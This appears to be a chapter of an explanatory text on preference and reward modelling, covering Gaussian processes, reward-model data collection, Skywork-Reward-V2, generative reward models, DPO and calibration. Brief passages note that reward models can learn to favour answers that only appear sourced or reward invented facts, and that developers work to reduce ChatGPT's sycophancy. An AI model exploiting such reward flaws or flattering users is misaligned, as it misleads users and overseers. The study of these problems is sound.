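In interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, some people gave a lot of weight to whether a patient had any dependents, but none to how many. A linear model can't represent this because it gives each additional dependent the same weight. If a person's scores for zero, one and two dependents are 0, 1 and 1, a linear model might fit them as 0, 0.5 and 1, which understates the effect of the first dependent and adds an effect for the second where there was none.

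Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, a paper whose authors include the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, replace the straight line with a rule learned for each feature:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \big[h_i(A_i) - h_i(B_i)\big]\right)$$

The function *h* is a rule that converts each value of feature *i* into points, which add up as before. Most features in the data have only three values, so each rule is a short table of numbers. The rules are monotonic, so raising a feature's value can either only add points or only remove them. One feature may also change the rules for the others. If every *h* is a straight line, the model reduces to the linear one.

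Each participant in two kidney-allocation studies had a separate model, trained on 70% of that person's answers and tested on the rest. The first study had 15 people with about 383 usable answers each, on patients described by dependents, life gained from the transplant, alcohol consumption and past crimes. The second had 40 people with about 330 answers each, on patients described by five features. The data also included 1,000 comparisons from each of five simulated deciders, which were programs that followed rules of thumb taken from interviews.

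| Average held-out accuracy | First study | Second study | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The four-point gain appears in data constructed to contain thresholds. On real people's choices, the learned rules predicted about as well as the linear model, probably in part because a straight line can't be far off when a feature takes only three values. The case for the rules therefore rests more on what they reveal about how a person chooses than on their accuracy. For one participant, the fitted model showed a jump between no dependents and one, almost no further effect of a second, and an effect of life gained only when the patient had no dependents. It predicted 78% of that person's choices, against 76% for the linear model, which missed all three patterns. Cousins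 and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test whether users understand and trust such models.

### Gaussian processes

Monotonic rules can't describe someone who prefers a room at 20°C to one at either 10°C or 25°C. A formula with a peak could, but one would have to know the number of peaks in advance. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) proposed a method that needs no such formula because it puts the prior directly on the scores, assuming only that similar options probably have similar scores.

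A function called the *kernel* says how similar. For a single feature, a common choice is

$$K(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

which gives the correlation between the scores of *x* and *x′* before any data. The lengthscale ℓ sets how far similarity reaches. With ℓ equal to 1.5 degrees, the score at 20°C has a correlation of 0.80 with the score at 21°C, 0.41 with the one at 18°C and 0.004 with the one at 25°C. A *Gaussian process* is the prior under which the scores of any list of options follow a joint bell curve with these correlations. Its samples are smooth curves with any number of peaks.

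Chu and Ghahramani combine this prior with Thurstone's model of noisy choice, so the best-fitting scores minimise

$$-\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \Phi\left(\frac{f(\text{preferred})-f(\text{rejected})}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\, f^{\top}K^{-1}f$$

where *f* lists the scores of all the options compared, *K* is the table of kernel values between them, *s* is the size of the noise and Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. The second term does the job that *w*²/2 did for a single weight. It penalises scores that are large or that differ sharply between similar options. Chu and Ghahramani prove that the problem is convex, so a program won't get stuck in a poor local solution.

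If 20°C beats 10°C in the first comparison, the fit raises the score at 20°C. The kernel spreads this increase to nearby temperatures, so the score rises 80% as much at 21°C and 41% as much at 18°C, but barely changes at 25°C. Each further comparison raises the scores near the winner and lowers those near the loser.

The exact posterior, the distribution of plausible curves given the choices, has no simple formula. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, and *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still does so two decades later. The result is a bell curve for every score, and the predicted preference is

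$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{2s^2+V}}\right)$$

where μ is the estimated score and *V* is the remaining uncertainty about the difference. Suppose the estimated gap is 1 and 2*s*² is 1. If the scores were known exactly, A would win 84% of the time. If *V* is 3, the prediction drops to 69%. Where there is little relevant data, the model thus falls back towards 50%, and researchers can use the same uncertainty to choose the next question.

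Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, gives the example of a fictional person, Alice, who has three favourite temperatures, for exercise, work and rest. After 19 comparisons, none of which includes 18°C, the posterior for the difference in utility between 20°C and 18°C has substantial probability on both sides of zero. After 40, the model correctly predicts, almost with certainty, that Alice prefers 20°C, although she still hasn't compared that pair. The example shows how the method works under ideal conditions, because Alice's answers contain no mistakes and temperature is the only feature.

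Chu and Ghahramani set the lengthscale and the noise level to the values that make the observed comparisons most probable after averaging over all the curves the prior allows. This automatic adjustment is one reason the method suits small datasets. They can also give each feature its own lengthscale, which can keep irrelevant features from affecting the fit but requires estimating one lengthscale per feature.

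Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, so doubling the options makes it eight times as long. This hardly matters for 50 comparisons, which involve at most 100 options. For 100,000 answers, the table *K* alone would have ten billion entries, though Benavoli notes that standard approximations can make computing time grow only in proportion to the data.

Having many features is a more serious problem for small datasets. If the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random options averages twice the number of features. With a lengthscale of 1.5, the correlation at that distance is 0.64 for one feature, 0.01 for ten and nearly zero for fifty. With ten or more features, a comparison therefore provides almost no information about other options. A longer lengthscale restores the correlations but limits the model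 to gentle curves, losing much of the flexibility that justified the method.

The fitted curve is easy to plot for one or two features, but with more features it is hard to inspect because the model has no short list of weights to read. The original method also assumes that a single score for each option underlies the choices. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* generalises the method to cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, by putting the prior on the preference between two options instead of on each option's score.

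### Borrowing features from a pretrained network

For text, a developer can use the embedding from a pretrained network as the features, leave the network unchanged, and fit only a linear model on top, which remains quick. (The network can also be a large reward model, with one person's weights fitted to its embedding.)

An embedding may contain 4,096 numbers while the person has made only 20 choices, so countless sets of weights explain all 20 perfectly. An L2 penalty, which is the *w*²/2 term applied to every weight, selects one of these sets, but that set gives some credit to every difference between the chosen and rejected options. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes or the liberal arts influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not. The L2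 penalty does not include this assumption because it treats all directions in the embedding alike.

Their remedy uses a language model to find a few directions that plausibly matter:

1. The language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each side.
2. It groups the reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films.
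3. It compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgements into a score for each option.
4. A regression finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts each dimension's scores.

The preference model then has one weight per named direction instead of 4,096 weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices. Among participants who only made choices, the model predicted held-out choices better with ten named directions than with ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

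Random directions are a weak baseline because they discard most of what the embedding contains. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the ten directions along which options vary most, is a stronger one. The named directions outperformed this method on dilemmas but only matched it on films. They captured about 15% of the variation between options for dilemmas and films, but only 6% for answers written by language models, a kind of text that Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test with human participants.

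The names also let people correct the model. After each choice, other participants saw three statements about what it implied, such as that they like humour. In one version they could keep or remove each statement, and in the other they could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The corrections set the centre of the prior, so the penalty pulled the weights towards what the person had said instead of towards zero. For dilemmas, this raised accuracy by 4.5 points with the keep-or-remove version and 2.3 with the scale. For films, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with the scale and did not improve with the keep-or-remove version. The corrections helped most after only a few choices.

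Yet participants preferred the profile that used their corrections in every case, including the one where it predicted no better. A person's approval of a model of their preferences is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate. This also applies to the food-rescue participants who favoured their fitted models.

### Asking in words

A person who says "I never read about sport" has in effect answered hundreds of comparisons between articles. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their judgements on new cases. The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some people open questions and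 others yes-or-no questions, and gave others invented examples to judge. For comparison, further groups wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles.

The measure was how much probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers, and how quickly that probability rose. Questioning beat the written paragraph in seven of ten settings. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the difference for moral judgements could have been due to chance. For articles, open questions clearly beat labelling examples. People generally found questioning no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

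Written descriptions of preferences can also mislead. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On average, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs about email addresses than with no information. People state rules and then don't follow them when judging a concrete case, and a comparison has them judge concrete cases from the start.

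Later work combines the two kinds of evidence. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) studied auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods and there are too many possible bundles to list a value for each. A language model questions each bidder and keeps an explicit table of bundle values, which it uses to bid. The best version came close to giving the goods to those who valued them most, with up to five times fewer questions than a standard method. But the bidders were language models working from short written descriptions, and real people may be less consistent and harder to describe in a paragraph.

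A developer could show a language model a person's past choices and ask it to predict the next one. Arcanjo and colleagues compared this with using the language model only to set the prior and then updating the weights by Bayes' rule. Both methods had the same description of the person and the same past choices. Direct prediction was never significantly more accurate on any of the seven datasets, and at worst it was 18 points less accurate. On four datasets it fell further behind as choices accumulated, so it made poorer use of the new evidence. The language model, Qwen3-32B, was fairly small and had its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a stronger model might close some of the gap.

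## How is a reward model trained on thousands to millions of comparisons?

A large reward model learns its features from text, so its designers focus on the data: which prompts labellers see, which answers they compare and how carefully they judge. Designers of a model built from fifty comparisons spend much of their effort choosing a prior and a short list of features.

### Choosing prompts and answers

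A reward model is most reliable on prompts and answers like those in its training data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) needed only one kind of prompt in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, because their model only had to summarise Reddit posts. They kept posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), to reduce the effect of length differences on the judgements.

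OpenAI's InstructGPT had to follow instructions of every kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions. They removed near-duplicates, accepted at most 200 prompts from any one customer and kept all of a customer's prompts in either the training or the test data. Labellers wrote the prompts for the first version, because customers had seldom sent instructions to the plain GPT-3 models.

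Labellers can also supply prompts by holding a conversation. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had people chat with Anthropic's models and choose between two replies at every turn, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. To collect data on harm, they asked people to provoke bad replies and pick the more harmful one, so these conversations tended to get worse as they went on. The researchers came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have labellers pick the better reply.

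The network learns little from comparing two nearly identical answers. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the two answers therefore came from different versions of the model, with different settings for how random the sampling was. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from current and earlier policies with those the Reddit posters had written. The mix also has to change during the project, because an improved policy produces answers unlike those the reward model trained on, and the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as a result. So Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest model's answers before each round of training.

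### Telling labellers what to look for

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers closely, after those in Ziegler and colleagues' project had rewarded copied sentences. The instructions listed six qualities of a summary, roughly in order of weight: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness and style. Labellers first wrote down, without seeing the post, what they thought each summary meant. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. They then rated their confidence that one summary was better on a nine-point scale.

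Bai and colleagues largely let labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and numbers would make up for lighter checking. They told labellers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and labellers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to favour answers that only appear to have a source.

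Developers also have to decide which quality takes priority when two conflict. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in their final evaluation they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, under different guidelines, and trained a reward model on each set. Each model was more accurate than the other on tests of the quality it was trained to judge.

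To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but these carry less information than 36 separate comparisons, because the order of the eight adjacent pairs implies the order of the other 28. Meta instead asked labellers to compare two answers at a time, mainly to cover a wider range of prompts.

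### Checking the judgements

Stiennon and colleagues gave new labellers paid training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. About 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers. Most other pairs went to a single labeller, which produced more comparisons for the same money. Bai and colleagues instead spot-checked how well labellers wrote, guessing that those who held interesting conversations would also judge well. At first, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of their data.

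Discarding doubtful judgements may not improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out low-confidence choices, or the work of labellers who agreed less with others, generally did not help and often made the model worse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) filtered much more heavily for Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset. Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements of each pair that were closest to each other, then dropped pairs where these three still differed widely or averaged out to no preference, which left 7,118 pairs. Having several judgements of each pair made it easier to tell whether the pair was doubtful or a labeller was careless.

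All of these checks assume that a person is making the judgement. Cox (2026) reported in the 404 Media news article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The report is based on interviews with anonymous contractors and on internal documents. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One person admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter. Mercor, a company that had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it forbids the use of language models and removes anyone it catches. We can't tell from this evidence what share of the judgements came from AI.

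The rules for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, suggest that AI use is hard to detect. Reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the rules describe as unreliable. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very quick work, and they don't tell suspects which signs they noticed. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so someone who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on that answer leaves little evidence except the timing.

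A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. A few such people do limited damage. If 5% of labellers always reverse their choices, a 90% preference appears in the data as 86%. The fitted gap between the scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8, but the preferred answer still scores higher. Labellers' use of AI could do more damage, because those who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes, and collecting more of their judgements won't average them out.

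### How large the datasets were

The main published datasets grew about twentyfold between 2020 and 2023.

| Source | Year | What labellers compared | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Answers to customers' and labellers' prompts | 33,000 training prompts with 4 to 9 answers each |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Replies in conversations | About 162,000 comparisons |
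| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Replies in conversations | 1,418,091 comparisons |

If labellers ranked every answer, the InstructGPT prompts yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Meta added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets to its own.

### From language model to reward model

The new output layer that turns a copied language model into a reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding *h*,

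$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

where *w* is a list of weights as long as the embedding and *b* is a constant. Wang and colleagues use the embedding at the token that marks the end of the answer. These networks process text from left to right, so only the embedding at the end can reflect the whole answer. The network scores the two answers separately, with the same weights. Training normally adjusts the rest of the network along with the new layer, so the embedding also changes to suit the task.

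Almost everything a reward model can recognise, from grammar to the name of a president, comes from pretraining. The comparisons mainly teach it which of these things people prefer. They couldn't teach a network to read, because each has only two possible outcomes and so provides at most one bit of information. The outcomes of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would fit in about 180 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph, while the network has billions of weights.

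Meta started its reward models from versions of the chat model itself, so that both would contain the same information. If the policy can write about things the reward model has no information on, the reward model may give high scores to invented facts. Ouyang and colleagues accepted some of this risk. Their largest policy had 175 billion weights but their reward model had only 6 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable and required far more computing.

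Some developers add a stage between pretraining and training on human comparisons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers first trained the preference model on public data from Reddit, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and Wikipedia edits that reverted vandalism. The model then needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy, and its final accuracy was often higher. Bai and colleagues also used this stage.

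### Why one pass is usually enough

Stiennon and colleagues, Bai and colleagues and the Llama 2 team always or nearly always trained on each comparison only once. The Llama 2 team had found that longer training could lead to overfitting, where a network fits its training data better but predicts new data worse. A large network can memorise which answers won, and the loss keeps falling as the network widens the gaps between the scores of winning and losing answers, just as it did when all five choices favoured a local grant applicant. The prior prevents this in a small-data model, and stopping after one pass does much to prevent it in a large reward model.

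Rankings make overfitting possible even within one pass. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network trained on the same answer up to eight times at different moments, and it overfitted before the pass was over. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together and averaging their losses:

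$$\text{loss for one prompt} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Here *K* is the number of answers, and the fraction divides by the number of pairs. All the pairs now contribute to a single update. This also takes less compute, since the network processes each of the nine answers once and reuses its score in all eight of its pairs. The averaging also stops prompts with long rankings from dominating, as Lambert explains in his textbook. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

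### Setting the zero and using the strength of a preference

After training, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by a constant so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the Reddit authors' summaries. The shift changes no predicted preference, but it makes a score of zero mean roughly "as good as typical human writing". Without it, the range of scores can look odd. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' models scored the answers in a standard test between −33.5 and 2.7.

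Many labelling forms also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Meta used this by subtracting a margin *m* from the gap, with a larger *m* for stronger preferences:

$$\text{margin loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the ordinary loss by *m* instead, which is like repeating a strongly preferred pair *m* times in the data. Suppose a labeller called one answer "much better", so *m* is 3. The table gives the resulting push on each score.

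| Current gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Loss multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At a gap of 1, the two methods have almost the same effect. At a gap of 4, the multiplied loss has nearly stopped pushing the scores apart, but the margin still does so because it requires a large gap for strong preferences. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs where one answer was clearly better. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained from scratch with the margin and with the plain loss both scored 91.5%, and multiplying the loss raised this to 92.7%.

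### Comparisons against ratings on the same answers

Wang and colleagues ran these tests to find out whether comparisons train a better reward model than ratings. Earlier datasets had either comparisons or ratings, not both for the same answers. For HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers rated both answers to each prompt for helpfulness and other qualities on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained models on each kind of judgement, starting from the same language model with 70 billion weights, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

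| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicting the helpfulness rating | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then Bradley–Terry multiplied by strength | 93.7% |

The 0.3-point difference between the best model of each kind could easily be due to chance. Plain comparisons did somewhat worse, which fits Whitfill and Slocum's argument that such comparisons leave out how much better one answer is than the other. Ratings and comparisons also seem to complement each other. In 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one answer. But the labellers rated the answers before comparing them, so the ratings may have influenced the comparisons.

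The choice also affects how developers can use the scores. A model trained on ratings predicts a number from 0 to 4 with a fixed meaning, so a developer can discard every answer below 3, whatever the prompt. With Bradley–Terry scores, a developer can only pick out the better answers to the same prompt.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 and 26 million pairs

By 2025, public datasets contained tens of millions of preference pairs, many of them labelled by language models, yet open reward models had largely stopped improving. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suspected that the data was the reason. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million, after people checked a small part and language models checked much of the rest.

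The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. For each pair, a language model described the task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed and how to judge this case. People then checked the pair under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Each round then went as follows:

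1. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
2. For each human-checked pair, they looked up similar unchecked pairs, taking more of them where the reward model had done badly.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote. Their prompts included similar pairs with the human verdicts as examples.

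In the second step, the number of similar pairs added depended on *p*, the probability the reward model gave to the human choice. It was eight if *p* was 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8(1 − *p*), rounded up. A pair the model got wrong added eight new ones, while a pair it got right with 90% confidence added one. People's judgements served mainly as a test and as worked examples, and language models supplied most of the labels for training.

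The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without anyone checking them by hand. One filter kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its existing label, and passed the others to the language models. Another filter used a separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. It kept a pair if this model agreed with the label and either the language models or the best reward model did too. The separate model is a useful safeguard because a reward model that selects its own training data could reinforce its mistakes.

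The resulting reward models were trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The main model, with 8 billion weights, averaged 85.8% on seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. A version with only 1.7 billion weights also beat that earlier model, averaging 75.2%.

Experiments on an early version with 16 million pairs suggest that quality mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the small starting dataset, but accuracy kept rising as the researchers added filtered pairs. Training on about 290,000 of the filtered pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, was enough to beat the previous best open model. Many of the rejected pairs were evidently mislabeled, because swapping the winner and loser made them useful. A final model that was also trained on reversed pairs averaged 88.6%.

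To find out which part of the checking helped, Liu, Zeng and colleagues repeated the first round with parts removed. Filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples made them 0.9 points more useful than they were alone. A further experiment varied what the people had to work with:

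| What people had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers only | 0.4 points |
| The language model's description of the pair as well | 1.1 points |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 3.2 points |

The groups used different sets of pairs, and that difference alone could shift the result by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgement may not be real. The value came from people who checked facts and ran code, often with AI's help. OpenAI's contractors were breaking a rule when they used AI, but the Skywork results suggest that AI can be useful for gathering evidence and that the harm comes from letting it make the decision. These experiments covered only one of the eight rounds, and stronger language models might need less human guidance.

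### Reward models that write before they score

A standard reward model gives its score without visible reasoning. A *generative reward model* keeps the language model's usual output layer and writes an assessment of the answers that includes their scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and described it in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Given a prompt and some answers, it writes principles for judging that case, then a critique of each answer, then a score from 1 to 10 for each.

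Because the model samples its text, it can judge the same answers several times and reach different scores, whereas an ordinary reward model would return the same number each time. The researchers add up these scores. The totals also allow finer distinctions, since two answers that both get 7 in one assessment might total 55 and 51 over eight. DeepSeek also trained an ordinary reward model to judge the critiques, so that the total could leave out scores from the poor ones.

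The training still relies on preference data. The model writes an assessment and gets a reward of 1 if it gave the preferred answer the highest score, and −1 if not. Reinforcement learning then makes successful ways of judging more likely. Good principles improved accuracy on one set of difficult pairs. The language model Gemma was right 59% of the time without principles, 64% with its own, and 68% with principles that the researchers selected because they led to correct verdicts.

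It is less clear that writing out reasoning first makes a reward model more accurate overall. DeepSeek's generative model scored about 7 and 11 points above its Bradley–Terry model of the same size on two of four tests, but about 3 and 6 points below it on the other two. The smaller Skywork model, trained on better data, later beat the generative model on all four. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained to write labellers' reasons before choosing reached 88.1%, while those trained only to name the better answer reached 90.0%. But these models had only about 6,600 examples and learned by imitating the labellers' reasons, whereas DeepSeek rewarded any reasoning that led to the right verdict.

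Reasoning helps most when a judge can work out the answer. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs of responses, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini chose correctly in every coding example, while the main Skywork model did so in 79%. On knowledge questions, the Skywork model did better, with 77% correct against 68%. Writing out an assessment also takes more computation, because it can run to hundreds of tokens, while an ordinary reward model needs about as much computation as generating a single token.

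### Training the policy without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, goes the other way and dispenses with the separate reward model. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Written in full, with *Z(x)* as the number that makes the probabilities for prompt *x* add up to one, this is

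$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing *Z(x)* would mean adding up over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels:

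$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\rho(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\rho(B \mid x)}\right)$$

The formula now contains only the policy and the model it started from. Developers can replace π* with the policy they are training and adjust it to maximise the probability that the formula gives to the labellers' choices. The loss is the usual one, with β log(π/ρ) as the score. The policy therefore contains an *implicit reward model*, because anyone with both models can score an answer by how much more likely training has made it. In the earlier example with three equally likely answers and β equal to 1, the best policy gave them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The logarithm of 67/24 is about 1, which is the gap between the top two rewards.

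Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this form can represent any reward function, up to a prompt-dependent constant that comparisons can't determine. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 2 means that the odds between two answers have shifted by a factor of *e*²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Spread over an answer of 200 tokens, that is only about a 10% change in the probability of each token.

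DPO is simpler because the policy doesn't write new answers during training, but it learns only from answers already in the dataset, which is its main weakness. In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as reinforcement learning with PPO, the standard algorithm. Wang and colleagues got a different result with a 70-billion-weight model. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, the starting model scored 55.7, the best DPO version 52.9, PPO 58.6 and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, 85.0. The gap between PPO and REINFORCE shows that the choice of algorithm matters a lot, not only whether there is a reward model. Another language model judged the answers in these tests. The REINFORCE version also wrote longer answers, but it still led clearly on a second test that corrects for length.

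### What people still judge

For some tasks, developers no longer need a learned score, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against a set of tests, and reinforcement learning can use the result directly. The Skywork and DeepSeek papers both explain that most requests have no reference answer and that simple rules can't capture what people want from them. Both also show how AI labels and written criteria can do much of the judging for these requests. Both used preference data to decide which AI judgements to trust. Skywork used human-checked pairs to test its reward models and guide its AI labellers, and DeepSeek rewarded its model for agreeing with existing labels.

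OpenAI still has people judge answers directly. Leaked documents reported in Cox (2026), *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describe hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of possible replies. Part of their task is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. The style required in one guide is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which no unit test can check. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Developers could use such ratings to train a reward model, test one or revise their written criteria.

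*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, on casilli.fr, quotes a statement to the Guardian in which Google described a more limited role for its raters. Google said that suppliers employ them to give outside feedback on its products, and that their ratings are among many pieces of data that help it measure how well its systems work.

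## How is a preference model tested?

Developers test small and large preference models in the same basic way. They set some comparisons aside before fitting the model, then count how often it gives the preferred option the higher score. This share is the *held-out accuracy*, and random guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy on the training comparisons is almost no evidence of how well the model predicts new ones, since a flexible enough model can fit even preferences assigned by coin toss.

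Developers put all the comparisons from one prompt in either the training set or the test set. If a ranking of nine answers supplies pairs to both, the network may already have learned which of those answers tend to win before it is tested on them.

Even with a clean split, the held-out comparisons usually come from the same labellers as the training ones, so a model can score higher by learning those labellers' shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it.

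### Log loss and calibration

Accuracy also doesn't measure a model's confidence, but *log loss*, the loss used in the Bradley–Terry fit, does. It is the average of −log *p* over the held-out comparisons, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice that was made. Suppose two models each predict 70 of 100 held-out choices correctly, but the first gives every prediction a probability of 70% and the second 99%. The first model's log loss is 0.61 and the second's is 1.39. Always answering 50% gives 0.69, so the second model's probabilities are worse than no information.

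Log loss is hard to interpret on its own, because a value of 0.61 may mean that the model fails to capture part of the person's preferences or that the person chooses erratically. A single confident mistake can also distort the result of a small test. If the person makes a choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.1%, that comparison has a loss of 6.9, which adds 0.14 to the average over 50 comparisons.

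A model is *calibrated* if the outcomes it rates at 80% happen 80% of the time. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts the predictions into bins by their probability and averages the gap between what the model predicted and what happened:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed share}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\,\big|$$

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that calibration is easy to mismeasure on preference datasets. These datasets record which answer won, and if we check only the probability the model gave the winner, the observed share of wins is 100% in every bin. Suppose a model gives one answer in each of ten pairs an 80% chance of winning and is right eight times, which is perfect calibration. Checking only the winners gives eight predictions of 80% and two of 20%, all of which came true, so the calculated error is 0.32 instead of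 zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every pair in both orders, with opposite labels.

A model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless, so developers also need accuracy. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate, though some models do well on only one of the two measures.

Good probabilities are useful when someone can act on them. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that produces a spread of possible scores for each answer. Setting aside the 30% of helpfulness pairs on which the model was least certain raised its accuracy from 81% to 88%. A model built from little data could leave such pairs for the person to judge.

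In RLHF, a calibrated score predicts how often people will prefer the new policy's answers to the old ones. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were very well calibrated when trained on helpfulness data alone, and slightly under-confident when also trained on harmlessness data. They rely on this calibration only within the range of scores they had checked. Developers can correct over- or under-confidence by scaling all the score gaps to fit a separate set of comparisons. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the right correction varies by prompt and goes out of date as the policy changes during training.

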